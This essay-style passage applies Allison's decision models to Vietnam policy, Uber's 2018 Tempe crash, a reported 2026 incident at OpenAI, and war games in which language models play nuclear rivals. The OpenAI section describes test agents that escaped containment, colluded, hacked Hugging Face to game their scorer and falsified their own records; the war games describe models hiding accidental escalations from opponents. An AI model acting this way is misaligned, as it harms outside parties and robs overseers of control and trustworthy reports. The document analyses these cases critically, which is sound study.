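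The calculation then has to include the value of postponing defeat. Suppose a president puts the drawbacks of a step at 10 and the value of postponing defeat until after the election at 20. If the step has an 80 per cent chance of achieving this, its expected benefit is 16, which outweighs the drawbacks even if the step does nothing to win the war. More accurate forecasts of victory would help a president who was mistaken about the odds, but they would not stop this one from taking the step. The presidents Ellsberg describes were in this second position, and needed a different incentive to act differently.

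The rules fit Johnson's refusal to call up the reserves, and they fit the officials who supported bombing with little hope that it would work. But Ellsberg derived the rules from decisions he already knew about, so the fit is weaker evidence than it seems. The rules also do not explain much about why Johnson went to war in 1965. He had won an election by a landslide the previous November and would not face another for more than three years. He may have feared that losing Vietnam would ruin his domestic programme or hurt him in the 1968 election, but in that case he was worried about more than the next election.

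Gelb and Betts (1979), in *The Irony of Vietnam*, agreed that leaders mostly understood the odds. Leslie Gelb had directed the work on the Pentagon Papers. He and Richard Betts argued that the policy failed but the system for making it worked, because policymakers consistently pursued the aim most of the political class shared, stopping the spread of communism. They also found compromises between those who wanted a bigger war and those who wanted a smaller one, and considered nearly every view.

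The argument is uncomfortable because it identifies no breakdown that could be repaired. A government can weigh its options, compromise sensibly and still fail if hardly anyone questions the aim. But a system that worked would surely have tested the aim, and the US government adopted the domino theory before asking its own experts about it. The claim that everyone got a hearing also depends on what counts as one.

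James Thomson, an Asia specialist who had served on the White House staff, described in the *Atlantic* in 1968 how the government had tamed its doubters. Colleagues treated Ball as the official devil's advocate. He was satisfied that he had spoken up and they were satisfied that they had listened, but the policy didn't change. When Johnson's aide Bill Moyers expressed doubts, the president took to greeting him as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Other doubters kept quiet, telling themselves that they should save their influence for a more important fight. Many of the State Department's best Asia experts had already been driven out in the 1950s by accusations that they had helped to lose China to communism.

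Staying quiet was often rational for an individual official. If he objected, he would probably have lost his access without changing the policy. But if all the doubters stayed quiet for that reason, each could believe he was nearly alone. Ford quotes Ray Cline, a senior CIA official, who found the agency an increasingly painful place to work as the White House lost interest in unwelcome analysis. Thomson had himself stayed until 1966, so he knew the temptation well, though he also had a reason to present it as hard to resist.

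### Leaders who had alternatives

Logevall's *Choosing War* (1999) disputes the idea that Johnson had little choice, arguing that the United States had a real chance to avoid the war between the autumn of 1963 and early 1965. French president Charles de Gaulle was proposing a neutral Vietnam. Most American allies doubted that the war was necessary or winnable, leading Senate Democrats privately opposed it, and much of the South Vietnamese population was tired of fighting. A settlement would probably have led to a communist Vietnam eventually. Logevall thinks Johnson could have survived that politically, and that he chose war largely to protect his own credibility and his party's.

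In February 1965 Vice-President Hubert Humphrey made almost this case to Johnson. He wrote that after such a victory over the Republicans, 1965 was the year the administration could leave Vietnam with the least political risk. Johnson responded by keeping him out of discussions of the war for months. Humphrey had spent his life in electoral politics, so his advice is hard to dismiss as naive about what voters would accept.

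The army officer and historian H. R. McMaster reached a similar verdict from a more hawkish position. In *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), he blamed the war on a "uniquely human failure" rather than impersonal forces. Johnson and McNamara misled Congress about how large the war would become. The Joint Chiefs believed that gradual escalation would fail but did not say so plainly. This was partly because each service had its own plan and partly because they expected Johnson to approve more force later.

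McMaster's evidence supports a structural explanation more than his conclusion does. Each chief had a reason to accept a small step and hope for a larger one, as in the bargaining that Allison's Model III describes. That doesn't excuse the chiefs, who had a duty to give honest advice, and nothing in the structure of the government forced Johnson to hide what he had decided. Ellsberg objected just as strongly as McMaster to blaming the war on impersonal processes. Time quotes him rejecting the view of the war as "a tragedy without villains" because it protected the deceptions of successive presidents.

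Earlier decisions help to distinguish the pressure on Johnson from the choice he made. Eisenhower declined to send American forces to rescue the French in 1954, and Kennedy refused to send combat troops in 1961. Both were as determined as Johnson to keep the South out of communist hands, but they could still take smaller measures, and did. By early 1965 those measures had run out, and another president with the same aim would have faced the same choice between a large war and a defeat. He might not have chosen the war, since Ball, Humphrey and several senators preferred to accept the loss, although none of them would have had to answer for it as president.

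## Two AI failures inside competing companies

The armies and ministries that Allison wrote about had followed routines for decades, but Uber's self-driving division was only three years old in March 2018, when one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as running code, to carry out tasks with many steps. In both cases a company was testing a technology that its rivals were also developing, and the test harmed somebody outside the company.

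### The crash in Tempe

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the Tempe crash to show how competition can contribute to what looks like a simple accident. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March, Elaine Herzberg (named in Fortune, 2019) was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo with Uber's driving system was approaching at about 44 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

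The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the system switched several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". At each switch it discarded its record of where she had been, so it treated her either as standing still or as travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber's designers had not allowed for people who cross the road outside a crosswalk.

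The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before it happened. Uber's engineers had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, to allow for a false alarm or for the operator to take over. After that second it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. By then it was too late, so the system sounded an alert and started to slow the car gently. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she had been looking down for about five seconds. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact.

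The failure to work out where Herzberg was going probably mattered more than the one-second delay. From the speeds the NTSB reports, the car was about 22 metres away from her when the delay began. Even if the system had braked immediately, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph, because Uber limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Without that limit, immediate braking at the greatest force Uber allowed would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph.

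### What Uber decided and why

Several earlier decisions had left the operator as the only real safeguard.

| Decision | Who made it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| **Delay hard braking for one second** | Uber's engineers | False alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres |
| **Switch off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests** | Uber, with Volvo's help | The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands |
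| **Use one operator per car instead of two** | Uber's self-driving division | A new tablet simplified the second operator's job, and Uber could run more cars |
| **Make the head of operations responsible for safety as well** | The division's management | None |
| **Seldom review video of the operators** | Supervisors | None |

The engineers had good reasons. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. Needless hard braking could have caused more rear-end collisions. Letting two systems control the brakes at once would also have been dangerous. But switching off Volvo's system removed a great deal of protection. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to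 less than 10 mph in the other three.

The change to one operator in the autumn of 2017 is harder to defend. The second operator's official job was to make notes on a laptop, which the tablet made easier. But a second person could also spot a hazard, or notice that the driver was watching television. A driver working alone had to watch the road and also look away from it to use the tablet.

Uber also had information that should have made it doubt this arrangement. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Supervisors usually checked the video only after someone had reported a possible violation, so they may well have missed others. Automation researchers had also found that people are very poor at watching for rare failures and become less attentive as the machine becomes more reliable.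 The operator in the crash had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and had won an award for her work in the last quarter of 2017.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who wrote before the NTSB had finished its investigation, also pointed to pressure on Uber's engineers to impress a new chief executive. This pressure does not appear in the NTSB's account of the company's operations, and the technical reasons are enough to explain the two decisions about braking. The pressure might explain why nobody waited for a better solution, but there is much less evidence for it than for the decisions themselves. Uber's wish to run more cars at once is better documented, because the company gave it as a reason.

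Uber's later changes show that a few months' work could have restored much of the lost protection. Before it resumed testing in December 2018, Uber changed its radar frequency, agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority, removed the one-second delay and went back to two operators. According to Fortune, Uber found that the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This does not prove that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph, because Uber by then knew exactly which crash it had to prevent and was testing at no more than 25 mph.

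The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, and weak oversight by the state of Arizona. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to act and could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. But even if this operator had been attentive, the 18 earlier cases suggest that another would sooner or later have been looking at a phone at the wrong moment, which is the reason to call the risk structural.

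Regulators did little to change this. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing self-driving cars. The federal government asked developers for a safety report but did not require one, and it did not publish evaluations of those it received. By late 2019 only 16 developers had sent a report, while 62 held permits to test in California. A company that took longer to make its tests safe could expect little help from the law in competing with less careful rivals.

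### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an "unprecedented cyber incident". It said that its AI had escaped from a test environment meant to be isolated and had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people share AI models and data (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

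OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which was working with METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a test of hacking ability that OpenAI started on 8 July with tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

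Each of these agents had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software. Many had impossible tasks, because the test's designers had not realised that some of the flaws were unusable. The agents looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They soon had a way to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Some joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

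The agents also studied how to change the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. The test score was a proxy for hacking skill, and the agents put a huge effort into raising it without doing what it was supposed to measure. American officers in Vietnam had done something similar with the body count to protect their careers.

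This investigation is the best public evidence on the agents, but it has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they would study and could remove any non-public information from their report. They say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They could not read all of the transcripts, which were very long and numbered over a thousand, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their findings.

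The larger gap concerns OpenAI's staff. The researchers did not examine earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, or how the company investigated the attack and planned to prevent another. Their report therefore contains a lot about what the agents did but very little about who at OpenAI approved the test, who was watching it and what they knew.

### What California alleges

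On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The complaint makes claims about decisions that the researchers did not examine. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately leaves them out or removes them while training and experimenting. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had evidence that its protections could not contain the models, and ignored obvious signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but then refused to provide details of all the incidents.

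In its complaint against OpenAI, California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). The state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and blames a company culture that valued growth and fast development more than safety. It wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay losses and pay penalties of $2,500 for each violation.

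OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. Its spokesperson told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident, and that it would continue to work with the attorney general's office.

No court has ruled on the allegations, but some have more support than others. OpenAI itself says its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, and the outside researchers established roughly how many took part. The claim about earlier warning signs has partial support, because Wijk and colleagues say the period OpenAI gave them to study began on 26 June so that it would include "precursor activity". Something relevant therefore happened almost two weeks before the test began, but this does not show that anyone at OpenAI saw it then and ignored it. The claims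 about what OpenAI knew and whether it put growth before safety remain allegations.

Whether the attack was foreseeable depends partly on how much of it someone had to foresee. One of the outside investigators published an essay on Planned Obsolescence about how much the attack had surprised them. An expert could well be surprised that hundreds of agents organised a joint attack over several days and still expect that a skilled hacking agent might escape a weak test environment. Much of California's argument requires only that an escape was foreseeable, because a better barrier would have been useful whatever the agents did once outside.

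Some of the decisions could have made sense on their own. A company testing how well a model can hack will learn little if the model refuses to try, so it has reason to remove some safeguards. That makes the barrier around the test and the people watching it more important, just as switching off Volvo's braking made Uber's operator more important. The agents had been communicating for more than two days before the attack began, so supervisors had some time to notice, but the public evidence does not show whether anybody was watching closely enough.

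OpenAI's way of supervising its models was not unusual, if METR's testimony to Congress is right. Johnson reports that METR said many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. This supports OpenAI's complaint about being singled out. It also makes the problem look more structural, since a second company with the same methods and rivals could have had a similar incident. But as Krasner warned about presidents, a shared pressure does not excuse a leader who could have resisted it. OpenAI chose when to run this test, and nothing in the public record suggests that it could not have improved the barrier first.

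Some of the harm also fell on people who had no say in the decision. The California Attorney General's Office argued in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, nor had Herzberg in Uber's. When outsiders bear some of the harm, a test can be worth running for the company even if it is not worth running for society as a whole.

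### Allison's models inside a company

Applying Model I means treating Uber as one person trying to develop self-driving cars quickly. That explains why Uber spread its operators over more cars, but not why it used motorised dummies to teach operators about pedestrians who step into the road away from a crosswalk, yet built a driving system that made no allowance for them. One person who expected such pedestrians would presumably have planned for them in both the training and the driving system.

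Model II makes this much less puzzling. The people who trained operators and the engineers who wrote the software each prepared for their own part of the work. Supervisors had cameras in the cars but watched the video mainly when somebody complained, and nobody had complained about this operator. The engineers relied on the operator to catch what the software missed. The division had no safety department and no formal safety plan, so it was nobody's main job to notice how much depended on one person staying alert for hours. Komer found a similar gap in Vietnam, where no large agency was responsible for protecting villages.

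But part of Uber's problem was that it had too few routines. Its policy was to test operators for drugs, for example, but it never tested this operator, even after the crash. The NTSB found no sign that she was impaired, so the lapse did not cause the death, but it shows how little the written rules affected what people did. Allison feared that organisations would follow their procedures when they should not, whereas Uber needed more procedures. This fits Bendor and Hammond's complaint that Allison undervalued routines.

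An analyst using Model III would look at the head of operations, who was responsible both for running the tests and for judging whether they were safe. If "where you stand depends on where you sit", such a person would tend to favour more driving. Uber evidently saw this danger, because after the crash it created a separate safety department and made the safety teams independent of the developers. The New York Times also reported in March 2018 that some employees had raised safety concerns with managers when Uber moved to a single operator, but Uber made the change anyway. To explain that decision fully, the analyst would need to know which managers heard the concerns, what they wanted and who had the final say.

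California's case against OpenAI is largely a Model I explanation. The state says that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them anyway because it preferred growth. Its lawyers have good reason to write this way, since they are suing the company and not its separate teams. But "OpenAI knew" can mean that senior managers had read a clear warning, or that one engineer had seen an odd log entry and another had doubts about the test environment. The first would be much stronger evidence of recklessness. In the second case, an analyst using Model II would ask whose job it was to connect the two.

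A few details suggest that routines mattered at OpenAI too. The company tested tens of thousands of agents at once, and some of the tasks in the test were impossible. At that scale nobody could watch each agent, and even a rare kind of misbehaviour could involve hundreds of them. The faulty tasks, the large number of agents and the imperfect isolation were probably each manageable alone, and their combination resembles the interactions in Perrow's normal-accident theory. But a historian would need to know whether somebody skipped standard steps for checking tasks and limiting the number of agents, or whether OpenAI had no such steps.

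There is not yet enough public evidence to apply Model III to OpenAI. That would require knowing whether security staff asked for a stronger barrier, whether researchers objected to the delay, and who decided. Rivalry among the leading AI developers is a reason to suspect that such arguments took place and that those who favored speed sometimes won. California's lawsuit may produce emails and testimony that would show whether this happened.

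### Software that behaved in unintended ways

All three models explain what people do, alone or in organisations, and that is nearly enough to explain the Tempe crash. The car misidentified Herzberg, but Uber's engineers expected an unfinished system to make such errors, and the system then followed the rules they had given it. An investigator can trace each rule to a person or team that had a reason for it.

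OpenAI's staff did not tell the agents to work together, attack another company or falsify their records. At least some of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, so the attack comes close to the knowing harm that Shah and colleagues call misalignment. Model II might explain why the barrier was weak, and commercial pressure might explain why OpenAI ran the test when it did, but neither explains why the agents behaved that way once they had the chance.

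Allison's models might also apply to the agents themselves, because they organised their work rather like a government department. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents divided up and passed on. The agents developed conventions for claiming, pausing or vetoing a job. Some ran experiments that risked their own scores to get information for the group, which is hard to explain if each agent was only trying to pass its own test.

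But a resemblance in organisation does not explain why the agents acted as they did. Allison could use an Air Force officer's training, budget and chances of promotion to work out what the officer was likely to want. The Soviet generals who shot down Anderson's plane were afraid of an invasion, and anyone can understand how fear affected their decision. Nobody has comparable background knowledge about a new AI model. The researchers could read the agents' written reasoning, which is more than historians usually have, but it describes what an agent was considering at the time and does not reveal how training shaped the agent's tendencies.

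According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to look for these deeper causes in future incidents. They would ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with it. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. If OpenAI's training rewarded agents for cheating, people decided what to reward and how carefully to check the results, and Allison's questions would apply to those decisions. If the behaviour appeared without any such reward, even a complete record of OpenAI's meetings would not explain it.

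## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face, so a government thinking of using similar systems in a crisis has good reason to learn beforehand how they behave under pressure. Several researchers have tried to find out through war games in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the leaders of rival states. One of the most detailed nuclear games is in *AI Arms and Influence* by Kenneth Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London.

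### Payne's 21 games

Payne used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two imaginary states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads, and the other had 347 but a much larger army.

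On every turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. Next, it chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, and wrote down its reasons. The signal and the action did not have to match, so Payne could measure how often each model bluffed. Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's choices only afterwards.

The models picked their actions from a ladder of 30 steps. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven were diplomatic, economic or conventional military measures. The top ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and population centres.

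In 20 of the 21 games, both sides signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. Payne gives the same figure, 95 per cent, for games with tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets. The figure for tactical use may be too high, because he counted every step from tactical use upwards, and two of the higher steps are only threats to destroy cities. Three times, a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. King's College London applies the 95 per cent figure to threats in its own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Actions at or above the level of tactical use were also much rarer when counted by turn rather than by game, making up no more than 11 per cent of any model's actions according to a critical forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*.

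The models differed a good deal, and the differences depended on whether the game had a deadline.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wins against other models, no deadline** | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| **Wins against other models, with a deadline** | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| **Games in which it reached the tactical level or higher** | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| **Turns on which its action matched its signal** | 72% | 75% | 50% |

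Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled and showed restraint, and lost. It reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of these games, but in every game with a deadline. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it noted the danger of retaliation but wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", ordered a nuclear strike and won. Claude usually did what it had signalled when the stakes were low, but 70 per cent of its actions in the middle of the escalation ladder went further than its signals. Gemini was the least predictable model and the only one that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war.

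No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting line, which made up about 7 per cent of all choices. Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

Payne's simulation also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident was told. Accidents happened in 18 games. The program prompted the models to consider telling their opponents, but none did. The models also treated each other's accidents as deliberate, much as Kennedy at first assumed that the loss of the U-2 over Cuba was deliberate.

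### What the rules rewarded

The game rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ended the game. In the contest over minerals, whoever held more territory on turn 15, the last turn, won everything. A nuclear strike on that turn could not bring later retaliation, whereas a real leader would have to live in the country afterwards.

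Some of the briefings also gave the models reasons to escalate. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, both sides read that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. The four scenarios with deadlines were also different crises from the three without, so the change in GPT-5.2 may be partly due to the wording about survival and defeat in the briefings. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the briefings, but he thinks the pattern is consistent enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadlines caused the change.

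The forum post objects mainly to the accidents, which could only escalate a crisis. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, two of them because an accident escalated a choice by GPT-5.2 that had stopped short of it. The objection is right that GPT-5.2 did not intend all-out war in those two games, and Payne reports the same facts, although he also writes that the model "proved willing" to reach that level. But GPT-5.2 had already chosen several nuclear strikes in one of the two games and a final nuclear warning in the other, so a small escalation was enough to reach all-out war.

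In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran a similar game and got a different result. They gave AI players a border dispute between nuclear-armed states and let the players set their own aims and describe their own moves. The players found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

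League and Dawson suspect that the goals in a game matter more than any tendency in the model. But they ran each version only a few times, and they acknowledge that their game differed from Payne's in two ways. They estimate that a few hundred runs with one model would be enough to separate the effect of fixed goals from that of a fixed menu of actions.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests that models may escalate because of the texts they were trained on. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them. Training texts and goals could both matter, since a model told to win may draw heavily on what it has learned about coercion, while a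 model with no objective may have little use for it.

### Earlier models and human players

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reported the first widely cited experiment of this kind. Eight imaginary nations, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not tell them that it was a simulation.

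All five models tested escalated at least at first, even when the game began without any conflict. The nations built up their armed forces although they could have chosen to disarm. Nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-3.5, the most warlike of the ordinary models, chose them in about 0.2 per cent of its actions in the peaceful scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm chose them about 7 per cent of the time, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

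The results from Payne and from Rivera and colleagues cannot show whether models became more dangerous between 2023 and 2026, because only Payne started with two nuclear rivals already in a crisis, under rules that rewarded escalation. The newer models write far more elaborate strategic reasoning, including assessments of what an opponent believes about them, but this did not make them more willing to concede anything.

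Neither experiment had human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president on a crisis with China near Taiwan. They first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then responded after it misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game 80 times for each set-up, simulating the discussion among six advisers.

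Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The figure was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were no closer to the experts. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the new weapon pick targets. Among teams that began with a conciliatory move, 65 per cent of the human teams turned aggressive in the second round, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and about 85 per cent for the other two models. Payne says the study found the models "significantly more aggressive" than people, which overstates the results.

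The simulated advisers were also a poor imitation of a committee. Unlike the officials in the ExComm recordings, they made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told them to debate. Describing all of them as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no measurable difference to what the team chose.

One of the researchers, Jacquelyn Schneider, who also studied the Vietnam war games, has said that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", according to The Decoder. LeMay was known for his aggressive stance on nuclear weapons. Her comparison fits some language-model experiments better than others. The Taiwan game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether experts would have used nuclear weapons less often than the models in Payne's games.

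### How far the answers depend on the question

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and never in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised the rate to 93 per cent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave 37 per cent. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

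Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. This makes the results harder to interpret. A model may play to win if it treats the task as a game, or act more cautiously than it would in real use if it treats the task as a safety test. Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by leaving out the word "simulation", but they named the nations after colours, which is a fairly strong hint that the scenario is invented.

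A much larger test came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios, varied which country the model was advising, and put every question to eight models five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The models recommended a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

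These are single multiple-choice questions, so they leave out the pressure that builds up over many turns, but they do show that the models' answers are unstable. The five runs differed only in the order of the options, yet all five agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

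These games leave out most of the workings of a government. A single model plays the leader, receives a tidy briefing and has its orders carried out, except when accidents occur in Payne's game. In Allison's terms, the games test Model I with a language model as the actor. The model never has to find out what the air force can actually do or persuade a reluctant minister. Panda and Reddie conclude that such games teach us about language models but very little about how people would fight a nuclear war. League and Dawson reply that the two subjects are converging, because future decisions will probably come from people working with AI.

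### Advice and filtered information

Payne writes that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions". A military staff is much more likely to use a model to summarise intelligence, predict what an enemy will do or draft a list of options. Rivera and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon was testing five language models for military planning in 2023. They expect advice to be safer than autonomous action, but warn that busy officials might come to approve a model's proposals with hardly any thought. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach also worries about complacency among people who use such tools.

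An officer who asks a model only once will not learn that its answers are unstable. An official who already wants to make a nuclear threat can keep asking until the model recommends one, then report that the analysis supports him. If a model tends to choose nuclear threats when acting for North Korea, it may also predict them too readily when an American planner asks what North Korea will do next, though none of these studies tested this.

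A model that summarizes thousands of reports also affects which facts a leader sees. Software might have passed on the warning about Cuba's palm trees that Khrushchev apparently never received. But if many offices use the same model, they may all miss the same fact, and their agreement will look more reassuring than it should.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attack is under way. An analyst reports an attack 90 per cent of the time when there is one, and 1 per cent of the time when there is none. One such report raises the chance of an attack to about 8 per cent, and a second from an analyst who works independently raises it to about 89 per cent. If both analysts relied on the same model's summary, the second report adds nothing and the chance is still about 8 per cent, but a president who does not know this will believe it is 89 per cent.

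### Would a machine have held back?

Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, argues that machines would have lacked the restraint that people showed in 1962, when Kennedy overruled most of his advisers, and in 1983, when Petrov distrusted his computer's warning. A system that followed the doctrine or the sensor data might have accepted both the advice and the warning.

Payne's results partly support this. Kennedy ended the crisis by trading away the missiles in Turkey, while in 21 games no model made even a symbolic concession. But Claude showed something like Petrov's doubt in the scenario that warned of an imminent enemy strike. It noted that the intelligence had "significant gaps" and that acting on it might start the war it was meant to prevent, and it began by returning its forces to the starting line. Gemini, given the same warning in another game, launched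 everything by the fourth turn. How a model would act in Petrov's place therefore depends on which model it is. People were not always restrained either, since two Soviet generals shot down an American plane against orders. The forum post suggests giving an AI system the power to veto an escalation, but never to start one.

An article in *AI Frontiers*, an online publication on AI policy, argues that AI will not start a nuclear war but that people might. On this view, the danger lies in the judgement of people who use AI or fear a rival's, rather than in the AI's own judgement. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned, a leader may strike early if he believes that an enemy's AI can find his hidden missiles. He could do so without ever consulting a language model.

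The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that what military AI can do depends on institutions. A system needs suitable data and a clear goal, and an organisation has to supply both. Armies can do this fairly well for orderly work such as logistics, but in a nuclear crisis data are scarce and officials disagree about what they want.

O'Hanlon would therefore protect the human decision, while the argument in *AI Frontiers* implies that the human decision may be the source of the danger. Lindsay's argument raises a doubt about both, because a person's judgement depends on what the organisation around them provides. Petrov, for example, could compare the computer's warning with a separate radar report. If one AI system had combined the two into a single warning, he would have had less reason to doubt it. On the evidence so far, Lindsay's argument is the most useful of the three for deciding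 what to do, because a government can keep its sources separate whatever the next model is like.

### Promises of human control

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan) have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. North Korea has not, nor has Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Members of the US Congress introduced a bill in 2023 to require human oversight of American nuclear decisions, and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the principle of human control in November 2024.

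These promises are valuable because they rule out the simplest way for a machine to start a nuclear war. But governments can easily keep them without changing much. A president who has six minutes to read a model's summary and choose from options the model has ranked still controls the decision in the sense that the seven governments have accepted. Other states would also struggle to check whether a government was keeping its promise, because the software is inside its most secret command systems.

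The quality of advice could matter more if leaders have more tactical nuclear weapons to choose from. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that the United States, China and Russia are seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including with "more usable" tactical weapons for regional wars. In Payne's games, the models treated tactical strikes as a manageable step and all-out war as the limit, whereas human leaders since 1945 have treated any nuclear use as the limit.

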